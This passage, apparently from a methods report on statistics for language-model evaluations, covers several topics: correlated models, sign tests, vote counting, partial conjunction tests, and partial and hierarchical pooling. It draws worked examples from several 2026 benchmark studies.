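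The argument for some limit is that the assumptions matter most when there are too few models to check them. Researchers are still developing methods for meta-analyses with few studies. *Novel approaches for random-effects meta-analysis of a small number of studies* proposes two further kinds of interval that, in its simulations, were shorter than existing ones and came closer to including the true average 95% of the time. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* accepts two studies as the minimum for a meta-analysis but says that a robust estimate of τ needs more. Five is a reasonable rule of thumb for the limit in a robustness evaluation, but six models are not necessarily enough.

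Lin's guidance also refers to five *independent* models, and language models often have a good deal in common.

### Shared questions and shared scoring

Two models' observed effects can be similar because their measurement errors are related or because their true effects are. If r is the correlation between any two models' errors and ρ is the correlation between any two models' true effects, the variance of the average becomes

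[τ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ) + s²(1 + (k − 1)r)] / k

Errors in the models' estimated effects are related mainly because all the models answer the same questions. If the benchmark happens to include many questions that the perturbation makes confusing, every model's effect will look worse than it would on a typical set. Gringras's intervals already allow for this, because the resampling keeps all six models' answers to each question together.

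Shared questions make little difference to the wider map-reduce interval. If r were 0.2, the error part of the variance would double from 0.24 to 0.48, but the part from τ would still be about 8.5. More questions would shrink the error part. But for a claim about only the six tested models, the error part is the only variance, so ignoring r would make the interval too narrow.

A shared scoring rule is more dangerous, because adding questions doesn't reduce the mistakes it causes. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, for example, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested small open-weight models on multiple-choice questions and read each answer from the first character of the response. When one version of the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, many responses began with a word such as "The" or "Looking", and the scoring rule marked them wrong whatever answer followed.

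| Model | Other prompts | Reasoning prompt, first character | Reasoning prompt, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1% | 9.8% | 73.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2% | 18.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.5% | 19.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.3% | 12.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.7% | 10.4% | 89.6% |

The repair took the reasoning each model had already written, added the words "Final answer:" and made the model produce one letter. With the original scoring, the average effect of the reasoning prompt is −65 points, and the interval runs from −78 to −53 even when the five models are the unit of analysis. After the repair, the average effect is +1.3 points, with an interval of −3.8 to +6.4. The models come from five developers and their results agreed closely, but nearly all of the apparent effect came from the scoring rule, so testing more models the same way would have made the wrong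 conclusion look more certain.

### The effective number of models

The true effects for two models may be related because the models share training data, come from the same developer, or are linked by distillation, in which one model is trained on the other's outputs. Such models may have the same weakness, so the second adds less information than an unrelated model would.

The cost is easy to calculate if every pair of models has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of k true effects consists of k variances, each τ², and k(k − 1) covariances, each ρτ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

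τ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

An average over m independent models would have variance τ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

| Correlation ρ | 6 models count as | 20 models count as | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

As the number of models k grows, the effective number of independent models approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between models. At a correlation of 0.5, six models count as about 1.7 independent models, and adding more can never bring the count above two.

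Correlations are likely to be higher within a family of models than between families. If families are independent and each contributes n models, the effective number is k / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is now the correlation within a family. At ρ = 0.5, six models count as six if each comes from a different family, as three if they come from two families of three, and as 1.7 if they all come from one family. An evaluator who can add one more model should usually choose it from a new family.

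#### Why the tested models can't reveal ρ

It would be convenient to estimate ρ from the six map-reduce effects, but this is impossible if the models are all equally related. Suppose model j's true effect is

μ + c + v_j

where μ is the average in a wide population, c is a departure that all the tested models share, and v_j is model j's own departure. For example, all six models might have learned from similar data, which makes them handle sub-questions badly. This would shift every effect by the same amount c. The spread among the models comes only from v_j, so it contains no information about c.

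The spread therefore understates τ as well. If ρ is 0.5, half of τ² comes from c, so τ² is about 105, double the variance of 52 among the observed map-reduce effects. Dividing by 1.71 models and taking the square root gives a standard error of 7.8 points instead of 3.0, and a 95% interval of −27 to +13. This calculation ignores measurement error, which is small here. An evaluator who used 1.71 models but kept the variance of 52 would get a standard error of 5.5 points, which is still too small.

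Whether the evaluator needs this correction depends on which models the claim covers. A seventh model built at about the same time and in much the same way probably shares c with the six. The earlier intervals then remain valid for models of that kind, because the average they describe is μ + c. Models trained on different data or with different methods may not share c. A claim that covers them needs the correction, so the evaluator has to choose a plausible ρ from other evidence or show how the interval changes over several values of ρ.

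### Evidence from families of models

To estimate a correlation within families, researchers need several families with several models in each. Karmakar and Chatterjee's main set has ten models from seven families, ranging from 1.0 to 7.6 billion parameters. For each model and benchmark, they measured what they call the spread, the gap between the model's highest and lowest accuracy over four versions of the prompt.

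Larger models were not reliably more robust. The rank correlation between size and spread ranged from −0.24 to +0.47 across the five benchmarks, and none was statistically significant. A model's family looked more informative than its size in some cases. On SST-2, where models classify film reviews as positive or negative, the two Qwen models had spreads of 2.8 and 9.6 points, and the two Gemma models had spreads of 29.6 and 45.6.

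Llama, Gemma and Qwen each contribute two models, so it is possible to compare the average difference in spread between models from the same family with the average difference between models from different families:

| Benchmark | Same family (3 pairs) | Different families (12 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 9.9 | 20.9 |
| MNLI | 9.3 | 13.9 |
| AG News | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.7 | 14.8 |
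| MMLU-Pro | 4.8 | 7.9 |

Models from the same family were more alike on four of the five benchmarks. This is consistent with related models responding alike, but it doesn't give a usable value of ρ. The within-family correlation, calculated with standard formulas, is 0.79 on SST-2 and −0.86 on AG News. With only three pairs, the 95% interval for the SST-2 estimate runs from about −0.3 to 0.99. Spread also doesn't show the direction of a response, so two models with the same spread may respond to a particular prompt in opposite directions.

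#### Correlated answers and correlated effects

An evaluator can't use the rate at which two models give the same answers as ρ, although that rate is much easier to measure because a single benchmark provides hundreds of comparisons. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and both get the same 30 wrong. A perturbation might then make one model lose ten correct answers and the other gain ten. The effects would be −10 and +10 points, even though both models got the same questions right before the perturbation.

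Conversely, two models that make completely different mistakes may both lose 5 points when the prompt changes. In the scaffolding study, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2, which come from different developers, both lost 3.9 points under the multi-agent scaffold.

Agreement between answers mostly reflects whether the same questions are difficult for different models, and subtracting the baseline removes much of that shared difficulty. Agreement about which questions *change* under the perturbation is more relevant, but it still reflects both the shared questions and the models' shared traits. To estimate ρ for effects, the evaluator would need to measure the effect of each of many perturbations on every model. They could then subtract each perturbation's average effect over a broad set of models and check whether two related models tend to depart from that average in the same direction.

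#### Family and training recipe

Karmakar and Chatterjee treat the pattern within families as a possibility to investigate. With only one or two models per family, they can't tell whether models are alike because of their family, their training recipe, or which models happened to be in the study.

One of the ten models Karmakar and Chatterjee tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on outputs from its R1 reasoning model. They list it under DeepSeek, but an evaluator could equally well count it as a Qwen model. Its spread on SST-2 was 91.6 points, by far the largest of the ten, while the two ordinary Qwen models were among the most robust. Counting it as a Qwen model would change the Qwen family from one of the most consistent on this benchmark to the least consistent.

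The further training may have changed how the model responds to prompts. The first-character rule may also have penalised a model that tends to reason before answering, as it penalised responses to the reasoning prompt. To separate the effects of model family and further training, researchers could apply the same further training to base models from several families, and several kinds of further training to the same base model. They would also need a scoring rule that can handle every answer format the models produce.

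## Counting how many models or runs moved the same way

An average over a few related models has a wide uncertainty interval, so an evaluator may prefer to report how many models moved in the same direction, such as "four of six models got worse". Each model counts equally, so a single extreme result can't dominate the summary, and this method doesn't require the effects to follow a normal distribution.

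A count also leaves out the size of each effect. In the scaffolding study, the count is four of six for all three scaffolds, although their averages are very different. The four models that got worse under the multi-agent scaffold include Mistral Large 2, which lost 3.9 points, and Gemini 3 Pro, which lost 0.2.

A count and an average can point in opposite directions. If five models gain 1 point each and the sixth loses 20, five of the six models improved, but the average effect is −2.5 points.

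Two sets of results can also agree on direction while disagreeing on size. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) estimated five behavioural parameters for each of eight models from games about Greenland's sovereignty. The researchers then repeated the analysis without the games that fallback responses had contaminated. The sign stayed the same for 35 of the 40 estimates, but the old and new 95% intervals overlapped for only 13.

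### The sign test

The sign test shows how surprising a count would be if the perturbation were equally likely to move a model's score up or down. If k of n independent models disagree with the majority, the two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j models from n. The p-value can't exceed 1, and models whose scores didn't change at all are left out. When all the models agree, the formula reduces to 2/2ⁿ.

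| Models | All agree | One disagrees | Two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | n/a |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.004 | 0.039 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 0.0005 | 0.006 | 0.039 |

In a two-sided sign test, five models can't reach the 5% significance level even if they all move in the same direction. Six can, but only if all six do, as happened when the most forceful bias check lowered every model's accuracy on BBQ. Under map-reduce, four of six models moved in the same direction, which gives a p-value of 0.69. This isn't evidence that map-reduce is harmless, because the sign test counts only the direction of each change, and DeepSeek V3.2 and Opus 4.6 each lost 15 points.

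The test is also weak with so few models. If each model has an 80% chance of showing the true direction, all six will show it only 26% of the time, so the test will miss the effect about three times in four. Small effects often give each model about that 80% chance. With a standard error of 1.2 points, for example, a true loss of 1 point appears as a loss about 80% of the time. With 12 such models, the test would detect the effect 56% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 20 models.

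An evaluator can use the same test within one model by counting items instead of models. In this report's first example, model A lost 22 items and gained 6, which gives a p-value of 0.004. Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test. It suits right-or-wrong answers because every change is the same size, so ignoring size loses no information.

However, the McNemar test can miss changes that cancel out. In simulations for *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on fairness audits of clinical AI agents, the test rarely detected an effect that alternated in direction from one case to the next. Counting all the changed answers would capture more of these changes, but the count would be the same whether all of them were harmful or half were helpful.

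### Conditions for a meaningful count

The evaluator should fix the expected direction before seeing the results. An evaluator who has predicted a loss can use a one-sided test, which halves the p-value when the models move as predicted, so five out of five becomes sufficient evidence (p = 0.031). Choosing the direction afterwards doubles the rate of false alarms. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) used one-sided tests with preregistered directions.

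Choosing which result to count after seeing them all is worse. Suppose an evaluator tests six independent models on 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark, and none of the scaffolds has any effect. If the combinations are also independent, there is about a 32% chance that all six models will move in the same direction on at least one of them.

The count should also separate clear effects from unclear ones, because the observed sign of a very small effect is largely chance. "Two of six models improved under map-reduce" is misleading, since both gains could easily be noise. It is better to report that four models clearly got worse and two were unclear. Under the multi-agent scaffold, two clearly got worse, one clearly improved and three were unclear. The original count of four out of six does not show this difference between the scaffolds.

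The sign test uses every observed direction, so these labels belong only in the description of the results. McKenzie and Brennan (2024) explain that an effect's size and statistical significance should not influence how it is classified. Their guidance, *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, is a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook, a standard manual for reviewing medical research.

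Leaving out runs or models can make results look more consistent than they are. If a perturbation has no effect and an evaluator tests ten independent models, at least six will move in the same direction about 75% of the time. An evaluator who reported only those six could claim that six out of six agreed. Readers therefore need to know how many models the evaluator tested, including any left out of the count.

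The models or runs being counted also have to be independent. Suppose six models come from two families, and models in the same family always move together. All six will then agree by chance half the time, instead of the 3% expected if they were independent. The same dependence reduces the effective number of models in an average. A shared scoring fault can have a similar effect, as when the first-character rule made all five of Karmakar and Chatterjee's models appear to get much worse.

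Items can be related too. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of the software around a coding agent. One kept the full conversation in context, while the other shortened old tool results and responded when the agent got stuck. With a large context window, the second configuration scored higher on 61 tasks from the FeatureBench benchmark and lower on 26, with 96 ties. The sign test gave a p-value of 0.00022. But many tasks came from the same code repositories. When Lewis averaged the differences within each repository and counted repositories instead, the p-value rose to 0.096.

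Finally, the test needs enough units to detect anything. With three units, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25, however large the effects are.

### Names and hiring scores

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested in *AgentFairBench* whether a person's name affects the decisions that language models make about them. They wrote profiles of invented job applicants, loan applicants and patients, then gave each profile names suggesting a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The name was the perturbation, and the rest of the profile stayed the same.

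Four of the hiring results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In all four, names associated with white men received the lowest average score, the opposite of the bias such audits usually look for. The highest and lowest groups differed by only 1.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale.

To see whether the pattern repeated, the researchers compared the 12 original job profiles with 12 they added later. They ranked the six groups for each of four models in each half of the data, which made eight rankings. White men's names came last in seven of them and second to last in the other.

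A group has a 1/6 chance of coming last out of six, not 1/2, so the calculation differs from the usual sign test. For eight independent rankings, the chance that a particular group comes last at least seven times is

(8 × 5 + 1) / 6⁸ ≈ 0.00002

But the rankings are not independent, because all four models scored the same profiles and names. An unusual name could lower the score from every model at once. Morla and colleagues therefore treat the two halves of the profiles as the independent units. White men's names came last in both halves, which would happen by chance with probability (1/6)², or 0.028.

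Even this figure is valid only if the researchers named the group beforehand. The chance that any one of the six groups will come last in both halves is six times as large, or 0.17. The chance of a match is the same if the researchers used the first half to choose the group and the second half to test it. The two halves also seem to use the same five names for each group, so they may not be fully independent.

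Morla and colleagues acknowledge these problems and warn that picking the lowest of six groups after seeing the results leaves the error rate uncontrolled. They also give a less favourable count, which splits the results by prompt condition as well as by model and half. In that count, White men's names came last in 15 of 28 cases, compared with about five expected by chance. The researchers also report two other hiring results that narrowly missed significance, including one in which Black men's names came last.

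### Repeated runs and different models

If six different models move in the same direction, this is some evidence that the effect is common among models, whereas six runs of one model moving the same way are evidence only that this model's result is stable.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) illustrates the difference between counting runs and counting models. The researchers compared conditions using 12 matched random seeds for each of two models, Luna and Haiku. In one comparison, a measure called deadline loss was lower in the same condition for all 12 seeds with both models. The p-value was 0.0005 for each model, which is strong evidence that both respond consistently. But counting models gives only two out of two, with a p-value of 0.5.

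Runs can agree on direction while giving very different impressions of an effect. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), models played a game in which they could pay to avoid a shared loss. Grok 4.20's average total payment was 6.2 units higher when the risk was 90% than when it was 10% (p = 0.009). When the researchers reran the same prompt, the difference was only 1.9 (p = 0.44), so they did not interpret the original result as a response to risk. "Two out of two runs increased" would be accurate but would hide the reason for their doubt. (The two runs may not truly differ from each other either, since each contained few games.)

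#### Three runs per model

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studied a game in which AI agents could pay to discover a danger facing another agent, then post a warning. One experiment tested whether showing who wrote each warning made a difference. Malenfant ran 13 open-weight models three times in each condition, with 15 episodes per run.

When the warnings showed who wrote them, OLMo3.1-32B's team success rate fell by 22.2 percentage points. The standard deviation across the three runs was only 3.8 points, but the exact p-value was 0.25, the lowest possible with three runs, however large the effect.

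Agreement between runs can also mean very little when a model gives nearly the same answers each time. Granite 3.3-8B chose to pay to look for danger 3.3 percentage points less often in all three runs. With two agents in each episode, each run had 30 such decisions, so a difference of 3.3 points is one decision, probably the same one every time. More runs of this kind would lower the sign test's p-value without providing evidence about any other situation.

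Counting models instead of runs doesn't help much here. Team success fell for two models and rose for one. The other ten showed no change because the task was too hard for them to succeed in either condition, not because they were robust.

Both averages and counts hid some large changes in opposite directions. When the authors were shown, unsafe choices fell by 20.0 points for Qwen3-0.6B but rose by 12.2 points for OLMo-7B. The average change across all 13 models was only +0.4 points. Seven models made more unsafe choices, five made fewer and one didn't change, which gives a sign-test p-value of 0.77.

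To avoid this cancellation, Malenfant squared each model's average change on six measures and added up the squares. The total was significant at p < 0.0001 if each run of each model could have changed direction independently. But if all the models in a run tend to change direction together, the three runs have only eight possible patterns of signs, and the p-value rises to 0.25. The evidence for any effect of showing the authors therefore depends heavily on whether the models' results were independent.

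### Counting significant results

"Nine of ten models got worse" and "three of ten models got significantly worse" may describe the same data. The first counts every model that got worse, while the second counts only statistically significant results. McKenzie and Brennan call counting significant results an unacceptable way to combine studies. Its main fault is that it treats an inconclusive result as if it showed no effect.

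Suppose a perturbation causes the same real loss in ten models, but each test has only 30% power, meaning a 30% chance of detecting it. On average, three of the ten results will be significant, and a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that most of the models were unaffected.

The direction of the effects is much more informative in this example. With 30% power, the true loss is about 1.4 times the standard error, so each model has a 92% chance of showing a loss. If the models' errors are independent, at least nine of the ten will show a loss about 83% of the time, and nine out of ten is enough for a significant sign test. A test of the average effect would detect the loss more than 99% of the time.

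Testing more models makes the problem worse if the evaluator requires a majority of results to be significant. With ten models at 30% power, a majority is significant about 5% of the time, and with 100 models this almost never happens. Hedges and Olkin analysed vote counting in a 1980 paper. In lecture slides, Viechtbauer (2016) credits their later work with the general result that, when power is low, this kind of vote counting becomes more likely to miss a true effect as the number of studies grows.

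A count of significant results can still provide some evidence of an effect. If the perturbation affected none of the ten models and the tests were independent, three or more results would be significant only about 1% of the time. But the count is a poor estimate of how many models the perturbation affects.

### When a count is better than an average

Counting directions is most useful when the results are on scales that can't sensibly be combined. One study might report accuracy, another a helpfulness rating and a third the number of steps an agent needed. If each study defines "worse" clearly, an evaluator can still count how many found that a perturbation made results worse. The evaluator can also count studies that report the direction of an effect but not its size.

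AgentFairBench has this difficulty within a single study. Its hiring scores run from 0 to 100, while its loan prices and medical urgency ratings both run from 1 to 5. Morla and colleagues don't average across these areas, because one point means something different in each. Even the two five-point scales run in opposite directions, since 1 is the best loan price and 5 is the most urgent medical rating.

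A count may also match the claim better. Lewis used the sign test because his hypothesis was about which configuration would do better on more tasks, and because the test doesn't require the differences to follow a normal or symmetric distribution. He also reported the average scores to show the size of the improvement, and gave separate results for four models, all of which improved under the same treatment.

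An evaluator with every model's answers rarely needs to rely on a count alone. McKenzie and Brennan recommend presenting counts alongside any available effect estimates. They also warn that phrases such as "most studies found" can be unintentional vote counting, because readers can't tell how the writer classified the results. A sentence beginning "most models" has the same problem unless the individual effects are reported nearby.

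### At least how many models are affected?

Sometimes the evaluator wants to know how many of the tested models a perturbation affects. Benjamini and Heller proposed the partial conjunction test for this in 2008. It tests whether the perturbation affects at least u of the n models.

The version based on the Bonferroni correction needs only a valid p-value for each model. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and calculates

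p for "at least u of n" = (n − u + 1) × the u-th smallest p-value

To see why this works, consider the claim that at least three of six models are affected. The evaluator sets aside the two strongest results, then asks whether at least one of the remaining four models is affected. Testing four models calls for multiplying the smallest remaining p-value by four. With p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.01, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, the results are:

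| Claim | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| At least one affected | 6 × 0.001 | 0.006 |
| At least two | 5 × 0.004 | 0.02 |
| At least three | 4 × 0.01 | 0.04 |
| At least four | 3 × 0.03 | 0.09 |
| At least five | 2 × 0.2 | 0.4 |
| All six | 1 × 0.6 | 0.6 |

The data support the claim that at least three models are affected, but not that at least four are. Counting significant results would have given four, because four of the six p-values are below 0.05. The evaluator can test the claims in order and stop at the first failure without further correction. Three is a lower limit, so the other models may also be affected.

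This Bonferroni method works however closely related the models are. Fisher's method for combining p-values gives stronger evidence for three models (p = 0.009), but it assumes independent results and still doesn't support four (p = 0.08). The Bonferroni method also follows the same steps as Holm's correction, so the evaluator can name the three models.

For the scaffolding study, we can calculate approximate p-values from the published scores if we ignore the pairing of answers. A partial conjunction test on these p-values supports the claim that map-reduce affected at least four of the six models (p < 0.0001), although the sign test on the same data gave p = 0.69. The partial conjunction test uses thousands of answers to test for effects in these particular models, whereas the sign test uses only six signs to test whether losses are more common than gains.

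For the multi-agent scaffold, the same calculation supports an effect on at least three models (p ≈ 0.01): GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2, which got worse, and Llama 4, which improved. If the claim is only about harm, the evaluator should use one-sided p-values, which support harm to at least two models.

With enough questions, even a negligible effect can be statistically significant, so counting only effects larger than the equivalence margin is often more useful. The evaluator can test whether each model lost more than 2 points, instead of whether it lost more than zero. For map-reduce, the partial conjunction test then supports the claim that at least four of the six models lost more than 2 points (p ≈ 0.002).

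## When to pool, and how far

Gringras could estimate each model's effect to within 2 or 3 points because each model answered at least about 2,000 questions under every condition. Many evaluators have far less data. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) note in *HiBayES* that a single task in some agent benchmarks can cost hundreds of US dollars, and they expect evaluations with fewer than 20 results to become more common. With 20 tasks and scores near 50%, the standard error of an unpaired effect is about 16 points, so an evaluator couldn't rule out chance even if a model lost 30 points.

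Separate estimates this noisy can hide an effect that every model shares. If 12 models each lose 7 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 9 points, a test of any one model would detect the loss only about 12% of the time. A test of the average would detect it about 77% of the time, assuming that the errors in the estimates are unrelated.

Some questions are about the perturbation rather than any particular model. A team that maintains a benchmark has to choose one answer format for every model that will take it, and a list of each model's separate effect isn't enough to make that choice. Such a list also isn't enough for a researcher who wants to know whether a common scoring practice inflates results.

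### Conditions for one pooled effect

A single pooled effect is a reasonable headline if all of these are true:

- The question is about an average, either over the tested models or over a group that they can stand for.
- The effects are on the same scale, and a given number means roughly the same thing for each model.
- No model has an important effect in the opposite direction.
- The evaluator can justify the weights.
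- The result doesn't depend on one model.

Weights are easy to overlook because software often chooses them. The usual default, 1/s², gives the most weight to the model tested on the most questions. This produces the most precise estimate if all the models share one effect, but otherwise the average depends on how many questions the evaluator happened to give each model. Weights across tasks matter too. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that an image model with a poor overall rank could rank first when certain tasks had more weight.

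A study can meet the conditions for pooling one result but not another. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) studied how language models come to concentrate their attention on the first token of a text, even when it is unimportant. They pooled several models to show that a model's internal state helps predict when this will happen, and checked the result by weighting the models equally and by leaving out each one in turn. They then altered the internal state of three models. The later concentration of attention fell slightly in two of them (by 0.008 and 0.015) and rose in the third (by 0.056). Yang and Song reported these effects separately. The average change would be +0.011, which has the wrong sign for two of the three models.

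### A case that suits pooling

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer, a property known as faithfulness. One method is to change a step in a problem and see whether the model's answer changes as it should. Some published analyses include only problems that the model originally answered correctly. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) measured how much this filter changes the faithfulness score. The filter changes which answers count rather than the model's input, so this isn't quite a robustness evaluation, but the choice between pooled and separate results is the same.

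They gave four models arithmetic problems made of linked steps, then changed an intermediate value and checked whether the model gave the correct new answer. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of passing this check on problems the model had originally solved, divided by the odds on problems it hadn't. A value above 1 means that keeping only the originally solved problems raises the score. The last column is recalculated from the published counts without the model in that row.

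| Model | Problems | Solved originally | Score, all problems | Score, solved only | Odds ratio | Pooled odds ratio without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 1.84 | 1.47 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 1.33 | 1.76 |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.36 | 1.72 |
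| All four, pooled | 1,600 | | | | 1.70 | |

All four odds ratios are above 1, and I² is 0%. Only GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash have significant results on their own, so counting significant results would make the evidence look much weaker than it is. Pan and Pan had also chosen the pooled test as their primary analysis in advance.

The four models may well share an odds ratio, but their gains in percentage points would still differ, because those gains also depend on how many problems each model solves. The filter raised GLM-5.3's score by 7.4 points and GLM-5.2's by only 1.6, partly because GLM-5.2 solved 79% of its problems, so the filter removed few of them. If both models had an odds ratio of exactly 1.70, the filter would raise GLM-5.3's score by about 6.4 points and GLM-5.2's by about 2.7. A model that solves every problem can't gain any points, so Pan and Pan left two such models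 out of the pooled test.

#### What leaving out one model can miss

Pan and Pan's pooled result stays significant whichever model they remove. Removing GLM-5.3 makes the most difference, because it supplies 1,000 of the 1,600 problems and about 60% of the weight. Without it, the test statistic falls from 5.19 to 2.24 (p = 0.025). Losing that much data would have lowered the statistic to about 3.1 even if the other models had shown an equally strong association. The rest of the fall comes from their weaker odds ratios.

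Removing one model at a time can miss a problem that two models share. These four models come from only two developers, ZhipuAI and DeepSeek, so removing one developer at a time is a stricter check. The pooled odds ratio from the published counts is 1.49 for the two DeepSeek models (p ≈ 0.03) and 1.81 for ZhipuAI's two GLM models. The result also holds under this check, though only narrowly for the DeepSeek models.

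No version of the check can detect a fault common to all four models. All four solved the same kind of arithmetic problem, and Pan and Pan scored missing or unreadable answers as failures for every model. Treating those answers as missing lowers each model's gain by 0.1 to 0.8 points but leaves all four gains positive. The filter's effect on reasoning in ordinary language remains untested.

A stable average can also hide a model whose score changes in the opposite direction. In Gringras's study, Llama 4 gained 3.8 points with the multi-agent scaffold, but the equal-weight average was negative whichever of the six models was left out, ranging from −1.7 to −0.2 points.

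#### What an I² of zero can miss

An I² of 0% means only that the observed odds ratios vary no more than expected by chance. With four models, three of them tested on 300 problems or fewer, that can be a lot of variation. Cochran's Q is about 1.3, against an expected 3, but the 95% interval for τ runs from 0 to about 0.5 in log odds. If τ were 0.5, the filter would lower the score for about one model in seven.

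For a claim about models in general, the modified Hartung–Knapp method gives an interval for the odds ratio of about 1.2 to 2.4 if the four models are independent. If models from the same developer are so alike that each developer counts as a single observation, the interval is about 0.5 to 6. Pooling is still right for these four models, but the evidence for models from other developers is much weaker than the p-value of less than one in a million suggests.

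### Partial pooling, step by step

Partial pooling is useful when a model's own data are noisy but the models clearly differ. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how map-reduce affects a seventh model and can afford only 50 questions. The model gains 0.9 points, with a standard error of 9. The evaluator can combine this with the results for Gringras's six models as follows:

1. Average the six effects, which gives −7.0 points.
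2. Estimate how much true effects vary. The six observed effects have a variance of about 52, of which noise accounts for about 1.4, so τ is about 7.1 points. (The weighted formula used earlier gives 7.4.)
3. Calculate the weight on the new model's own data, τ²/(τ² + s²). This is 50/(50 + 81), or about 38%.
4. Take that share of the model's distance from the average. The distance is 7.9 points, and 38% of it is 3.0.
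5. Add this to the average, which gives −4.0 points.

Partial pooling changes the estimate from a small gain to a moderate loss. Neither estimate is precise. The model's own interval runs from −17 to +19. The partially pooled interval runs from about −15.5 to +7.5, even if we treat τ as known. If the seventh model is comparable with the other six, partial pooling reduces the typical error from 9 points to less than 6.

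More questions reduce the influence of the other models. The next table assumes that the observed gain stays at 0.9 points:

| Questions | Standard error | Weight on the model's own data | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.0 | 38% | −4.0 |
| 200 | 4.5 | 71% | −1.4 |
| 800 | 2.3 | 91% | +0.2 |
| 2,600 | 1.2 | 97% | +0.7 |

This is why partial pooling would change little in the scaffolding study itself, where most models answered about 2,600 questions per condition.

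The method can also turn into complete pooling without the evaluator intending it. If Gringras had asked each of his six models only 50 questions and seen the same six effects, their variance would still be 52, but noise alone would be expected to produce a variance of 81. Subtracting 81 from 52 gives a negative number, so the evaluator would set τ to zero, and the weight on each model's own data would also be zero. All six estimates, including those for Llama 4 and Opus 4.6, would become −7.0.

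An estimate of zero for τ can result from having too little data, so it is not evidence that the models respond alike. Even if the true τ were 7.1, the estimate would be zero about 30% of the time with six models and 50 questions each, assuming normally distributed effects.

### The case for hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates the individual effects and the spread between them at the same time. In the Bayesian version, the evaluator gives each unknown quantity a prior, which specifies how plausible each possible value is, and then updates it with the data. The analysis uses many possible values of τ rather than one, so it avoids the sudden collapse to zero.

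Luettgau and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that evaluators should use hierarchical models because evaluation data are nested. Repeated attempts belong to tasks, tasks belong to subject areas, and the same language models attempt them all. Averaging before the analysis discards information about how results vary at each level. A single hierarchical model can also handle unequal numbers of questions.

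In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling the answers gives an overall score of about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate is midway between the two scores. The researchers acknowledge that a simple average of the two scores would give a similar result, but they argue that it would not come with a reliable standard error.

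Luettgau and colleagues' most demanding example uses GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Four models attempted 165 tasks, usually ten times each, and two of the models did so at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks a model either passed every time or failed every time, so the researchers let each task have its own success rate. Their analysis predicted the results better when it included reasoning effort and task difficulty. More effort helped o3-mini on easy, medium and hard tasks, but it clearly helped o1 only on easy and medium ones. Averaging the two models would have hidden this difference.

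However, this is a better example of analysing everything together than of partial pooling across models. In the published equations, the effect of reasoning effort has a separate prior mean for each combination of model and difficulty, so data on one combination barely changes the estimated effects for the others. The pooling applies mainly to the models' general ability.

### Objections to partial pooling

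With few models, the prior largely determines τ. A second example from Luettgau and colleagues compares two language models, which is very little evidence of how much models vary in general. Their coding and reasoning example uses a strong prior, with a 95% chance that the spread between subject areas is below 0.2 in log odds, but the two areas turned out to lie about 0.9 either side of their midpoint. Thousands of questions were enough to override the prior. With 20 questions in each area, even with a spread of 0.2, the estimates would keep only about 10 to 17% of each area's distance from the average, so most of the estimated gap between coding and reasoning would disappear.

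A simulation by Longjohn and colleagues shows that a prior can determine the conclusion. Models A and B got the same scores on two large tests, but on a small one B answered 115 of 200 questions correctly and A answered 100. Resampling the questions gave an interval of −5.9 to +1.0 points for A's score minus B's. A hierarchical model gave −2.1 to −0.3, which correctly favoured B. But its priors had as much weight as 4,000 answers and put B's score at 52.5% and A's at 50%. If they had put B's at 47.5% instead, the estimate would have favoured A by about 1 point.

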